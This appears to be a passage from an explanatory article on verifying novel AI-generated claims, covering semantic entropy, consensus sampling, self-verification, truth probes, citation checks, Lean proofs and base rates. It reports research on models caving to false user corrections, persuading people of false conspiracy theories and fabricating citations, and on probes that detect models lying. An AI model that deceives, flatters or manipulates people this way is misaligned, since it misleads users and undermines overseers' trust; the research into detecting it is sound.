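Anthropic's statement about published work and Mestre's claim to have been first could both be true. If his group found the system first and didn't publish, even a perfect search of the literature would have found nothing. A search can prove that an idea is old, but an empty result means only that the idea isn't in the places searched.

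Dated drafts and laboratory records could establish who found the system first. To judge whether Claude found it independently, an outsider would need to know what was in Claude's training data and what the biologists told the agents. Mestre told CNN that he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

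If Anthropic's account is right, the finding could be new to Claude but not to science, which would make it P-creative but not H-creative. The dispute is also the reverse of the rice-husk case, because Mestre says that the system is real and that he had already found it.

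## Detecting fabrication and checking new claims

Novelty scores can't separate the supported claim about river silt from the invented one about rice husks, so anyone who uses a contrarian prompt needs a further check. The easiest checks use only the model, by measuring whether its samples agree, asking it to judge its own answer, or reading its activations. These can work well when the model has the right answer but fails to give it. They are much weaker on a new claim, because the model may have no settled answer to compare it with. Checking a new claim takes evidence from outside the model, such as a source, a proof or an experiment.

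### Semantic entropy

A model that makes something up often makes up something different the next time. Semantic entropy is a measure of this inconsistency. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C and the sum runs over all the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges. (Some versions weight the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them.) Without the grouping, "contaminated water" and "water polluted by sewage" would count as a disagreement.

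Suppose a model answers the cholera question ten times. If it gives contaminated water as the cause every time, the entropy of its answers is 0. If it gives water five times, foul air three times and touch twice, the entropy is 1.03, using natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30.

The Victorian physician's consistent answer of "foul air" would also have an entropy of 0. Semantic entropy can therefore detect fabrications that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that the prompt causes the model to repeat.

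Entropy can also favor a wrong answer. When asked the cause of a disease, a model with no training text later than 1850 might answer "foul air" nine times and "contaminated water" once. The entropy would be only 0.33, so the answers would look fairly reliable even though the one correct answer is the outlier.

### Keeping what most samples contain

The same idea can edit a long answer. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, had models write five versions of a text such as a short biography. A program lined up the versions word by word, using an algorithm that biologists use to align protein sequences, and found the passages that all five shared. A second model then grouped the remaining passages by meaning. The final text keeps a passage if

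versions that contain it / all versions ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the user picks. The second model repairs the grammar, or abstains if too little is left.

The method raised the share of claims that a reference text supported, by up to 31% over the average version according to the paper's abstract and up to 56% according to its introduction. The scoring may favor the method slightly, because an answer that abstains receives a perfect precision score. On questions with no valid answer, where abstaining is correct, the method increased abstention by up to 56%.

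Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can appear in many versions and still be false, and that their approach may hurt performance on creative tasks. The approach has a basic problem with contrarian prompts, because any threshold above 20% deletes a correct and unusual idea that appears in only one version in five.

The second algorithm finds where the versions diverge and asks the model to look for an error there. It suits unusual ideas better because it doesn't delete whatever is rare. On mathematics problems, it improved accuracy by up to 6 percentage points over majority voting and ordinary self-checking.

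### How wrong answers come to agree

It might seem that independent samples should scatter when they are wrong, so that agreement on an error would need some special cause. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests this in four steps:

1. Sample a model many times on one question, and take the most common answer.
2. If that answer is wrong, record α, the share of samples that gave it.
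3. From other runs of the same question, estimate how often the model is right and which wrong answers it favours. Then simulate independent votes with those probabilities.
4. Compare the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

The paper divides both quantities by a baseline, which cancels, leaving

φ = average α in simulated wrong runs / average α in real wrong runs

| Models | Multiple-choice science (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition maths (AIME) |
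|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open-weights models | About 1 | About 1 |

A φ of 1 means that the model's most common wrong answers account for all the agreement. Suppose a model picks "foul air", the wrong answer, 60% of the time, "contaminated water" 30% and something else 10%. Thirty-two independent samples will contain about 19 votes for foul air, and taking more samples makes foul air more likely to win the vote.

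The paper calls this part of the agreement "mechanical", a term that sounds harmless but covers a stable preference for a particular wrong answer. The analysis doesn't identify where that preference comes from, but a persona prompt could well be one source. If the prompt raises the chance of the wrong answer "foul air" from 5% to 95%, the samples will agree more and be wrong more often.

GPT-4.1's samples gave the same wrong answers more often than its tendency to favour certain answers could explain, especially in mathematics. A further simulation, which let the favoured answers vary between runs, more than accounted for this excess agreement. The contrast with the open-weights models is also hard to interpret because the two datasets were sampled differently.

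Agreement still ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But using several models instead of one doesn't remove the problem. The paper cites earlier research on more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time.

### Asking the model to mark its own answer

Self-verification drops the vote and asks the model whether a particular answer is correct. In principle, this gives a rare answer a fair hearing. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, showed a model a problem and a proposed solution, and ended the prompt just before the verdict. They then read the probabilities of a tick and a cross as the next token:

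s = P(tick) / (P(tick) + P(cross))

Elsewhere the paper defines the score as P(tick) / P(cross). Both versions rank answers in the same order but give them different weights in a vote. An answer with a 99% chance of a tick gets a weight of 0.99 under the first formula and 99 under the second. An answer with a 50% chance gets 0.5 under the first and 1 under the second, so under the second formula one answer at 99% can outvote 98 answers at 50%.

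The researchers compared the self-verification score with three others based on the probability of the answer's text. They used 500 mathematics problems and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, in versions with and without post-training. Self-verification was the best of the four on most measures, but its value depended on how they used it. Without post-training, the model got 48.8% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 55.2% when the score guided a sampler that repeatedly rewrote part of an answer and favoured the higher-scoring version, but fell to 33.7% with a sampler that discarded low-scoring unfinished answers, perhaps because half a solution is hard to judge. The post-trained version started at 80.1% and gained less than two points with either sampler.

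These results come from a subject in which checking a solution can be easier than finding one. A model that has never seen a measurement of bacteria in rice husks has no comparable way to check the claim. It may judge by style instead, as Mistral did when it preferred the longer answers it had written as a mathematician. If the persona prompt is still in place, the model will judge as the Victorian physician and can be expected to accept foul air as an explanation. Removing the persona before asking for a verdict is an obvious precaution, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test personas.

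### Lie detectors and the flat-earther

Truth probes, which read activations instead of text, might catch a model that says the Earth is flat while representing it as round. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on their fifteen anti-factual personas. Three models each gave one true and one false answer to each of 1,486 questions, for a total of 8,916 responses. For example, one question for the Victorian miasmatist is "Is it contaminated water, not foul air, that causes cholera?" An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, regardless of what the character believes.

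In the simplest setup, every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false answer follows a persona prompt. A probe could then get a perfect score by distinguishing the prompts, even if it detected nothing about truth. The researchers therefore ran a second test that put true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that only the answers differed.

Two of the earlier probes did about equally well in the first arrangement. The "Did you lie?" probe asks the model that question after its answer and reads the activations at its "Yes" or "No". Its training examples came from prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The DolusChat probe learned from true and false replies to identical prompts, so the prompt could never give away the label. These are the AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 would mean that the probe always ranks the false answer higher:

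| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers were under the persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe ranked the false answer above the true one about two-thirds of the time. A developer who saw only the first column would have thought the two earlier probes were interchangeable.

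The bracket test checks whether a probe detects lying or only disobedience. Post-training teaches models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying its training. The researchers separated the two by asking "What is 7+6?" and requiring the answer in square brackets, then comparing the true answer "(13)", which breaks the instruction, with the false answer "[11]", which follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the false answer higher. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked the persona answers backwards in the first arrangement. A persona prompt creates the same conflict, because a model playing a flat-earther breaks character if it truthfully says the Earth is a globe.

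But disobedience can't be the whole explanation. DolusChat had the worst score on the bracket test, yet its score hardly fell under the persona prompt. Conversely, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and on two similar tests for other confusions, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably other confusions they haven't found.

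They trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of the training questions came with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No", the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is labeled as the honest answer. (Lampinen's team had used "opposite day" examples for much the same purpose.) Given this training, the probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. The persona questions are a fairer test, and on these it scored at least 0.900 on all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter.

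These scores don't show how many of a probe's alarms would be mistaken in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions on which every model adopted the false belief, so half the answers in the dataset are false by design. The dataset also covers only single replies, and the new probe might do worse on a longer conversation such as the one about chakras.

The definition of lying matters most for a contrarian prompt, because a probe of this kind detects conflict with what the assistant would normally say. The assistant has no settled view on the rice-husk claim, so the probe may find no conflict. If the assistant shares a mistaken expert consensus, even a perfect probe would flag the correct hypothesis. With an assistant that shared the medical consensus of 1850, for example, it would have flagged John Snow's hypothesis that contaminated water spreads cholera.

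### Breaking an idea into claims

A check from outside works best on one claim at a time. FActScore, the measure that Ghosh and colleagues used for biographies, divides a text into separate facts and computes

score = facts that a reference text supports / all facts in the answer

A hypothesis needs a slightly different treatment because some of it is supposed to be unsupported. Suppose the model proposes that cholera can spread as dust, "as a trial in Dhaka showed". This breaks into at least four claims:

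| Claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The bacteria survive in dried river silt | A laboratory measurement |
| Dust from the silt reaches kitchens | Samples of kitchen dust |
| People swallow enough of it to fall ill | Known infectious doses, then a field study |
| A trial in Dhaka showed this | A search for the trial |

Only the last claim cites evidence that supposedly already exists, so it is the one to check for fabrication. If the trial does not exist, the hypothesis is no less likely than it was before the model cited the trial, but the model's other citations deserve less trust.

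A reviewer has to check both the individual claims and whether the conclusion follows from them. In the conspiracy experiments, models persuaded people of false theories with mostly true statements.

### Asking again without the conversation

If a persona or a long argument has distorted an answer, the simplest remedy is to ask the model again in a fresh context. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this with false corrections from users rather than personas. They chose facts that a model could state when asked in two different wordings, then pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns. When the model gave in, they saved the conversation and tried several ways of continuing from there.

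Llama 3.2 3B gave 16 correct answers out of 46 when it could see the whole conversation, and 42 when the researchers replaced the earlier conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models weren't statistically significant. Six larger hosted models gave 79 correct answers out of 87 with the conversation kept and 75 with it replaced.

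They also tried an automatic policy. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the software asked the question in one fresh context and a paraphrase in another. If the two answers matched, it returned that answer; otherwise it abstained.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model persists in a false answer | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The model is right after a genuine correction | 163 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

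The policy had almost nothing to fix in the first row and destroyed everything in the second. A fresh context removes good evidence along with the misleading argument. The same problem would affect a contrarian hypothesis, since the evidence for it may exist only in the conversation. Without that evidence, the model is likely to return to the accepted view, and two matching answers are just sample agreement with only two samples.

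A better design might give the fresh context the claim and the evidence, but leave out the persona and the persuasion. Dutta and colleagues didn't test this, though another of their experiments suggests that it is worth separating evidence from pressure. When a user made a false claim and included true evidence against it, the models answered correctly in only 33 of 115 cases by an automated count, up from 7 correct answers without the evidence.

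### Looking for the source

A retrieved document provides a check that asking the model again can't, because the document exists however plausible the model rates the claim. The check has three steps: confirming that the source exists, that it contains the claim, and that it is good evidence for it. Many authors evidently skip the first step. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page summarises an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

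A familiar author's name is little evidence that a reference is real. In an editorial about academic freedom, at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author, and some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

Searching for sources can also show that a claim is true but not new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant that its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Finding the solutions was useful to Bloom, but they weren't new mathematics.

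### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be checked without relying on agreement or plausibility. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program checks whether every step follows from the ones before, applying the same test to strange proofs as to conventional ones.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

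The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch reported that it also revised another 14. Lean is good at catching sign errors, because the next step then fails to follow. Hardly anyone had had time to read the other manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate.

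| Question about a result | With a Lean formalization | With a manuscript only |
|---|---|---|
| Do the steps follow? | A computer has checked them | A mathematician has to check them |
| Is it the theorem people wanted? | A mathematician has to compare the two statements | A mathematician has to compare the two statements |
| Is it new? | Someone has to search the literature | Someone has to search the literature |

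The second row is easy to overlook. Lean checks a proof against the theorem as typed, and a small slip in a definition can make a hard problem trivial. If a theorem assumes a whole number that is both even and odd, any conclusion follows from that assumption, and Lean will accept the proof.

An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), illustrates the third row. It included a Lean formalization of each result. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even if the proofs are correct, the release may have overstated their originality.

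A second model's opinion is a poor substitute for a formal proof. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that a writer for The Conversation asked ChatGPT about one of the October manuscripts, and the response from GPT-5.6 Sol described the result as a serious hallucination. That verdict may be correct, but it might also be how any model would respond to a very surprising theorem, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which.

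The manuscripts aren't evidence about persona or contrarian prompts because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts it used. Most contrarian hypotheses are about the world, so Lean can't show whether they are true. It could verify that a conclusion follows from an assumed survival time for cholera bacteria, but testing that assumption requires putting bacteria on rice husks and counting the survivors.

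### Why most claims that pass may still be false

Even a good check can leave more false claims than true ones if true ones are rare to begin with. Suppose a contrarian prompt produces 1,000 claims, of which 20 are true. A check passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It passes 0.9 × 20 = 18 true claims and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones, so only 27% of the claims that pass are true. In general,

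share of passing claims that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of claims that were true at the start, s is the share of true claims that pass, and f is the share of false claims that pass.

These rates aren't pessimistic. The new lie detector achieved an AUROC of 0.976. If its scores for true and false answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that passed 5% of false answers would pass about seven in eight true ones.

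A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes:

| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One check | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| A second check with independent errors | About 16 | About 2 | 87% |
| A second check with the same errors | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Asking the same model twice is closer to the last row than to the row above it. A literature search followed by an experiment is more likely to give independent errors. For 90% of the passing claims to be true, a single check that still passed 18 true claims could let through only two of the 980 false ones.

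Sample agreement could do far worse than the check in this example, because it is biased against unusual ideas. If it passed 5% of the false claims but only 10% of the true ones, 2 true claims and 49 false ones would remain.

Generating a larger share of true claims also helps. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were true, the original check would pass 90 true claims and 45 false ones, so two thirds of the claims that passed would be true. A prompt that requires hypotheses to fit the known evidence might therefore help as much as a better detector.

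A check can still be worth running before a more expensive one even if 73% of the claims that pass it are false. This one reduces 1,000 claims to 67 and wrongly rejects two true ones. In Si's follow-up study, researchers earned about $2,700 for each idea they carried out. At that rate, testing all 1,000 claims would cost $2.7 million, and testing the 67 would cost about $181,000.
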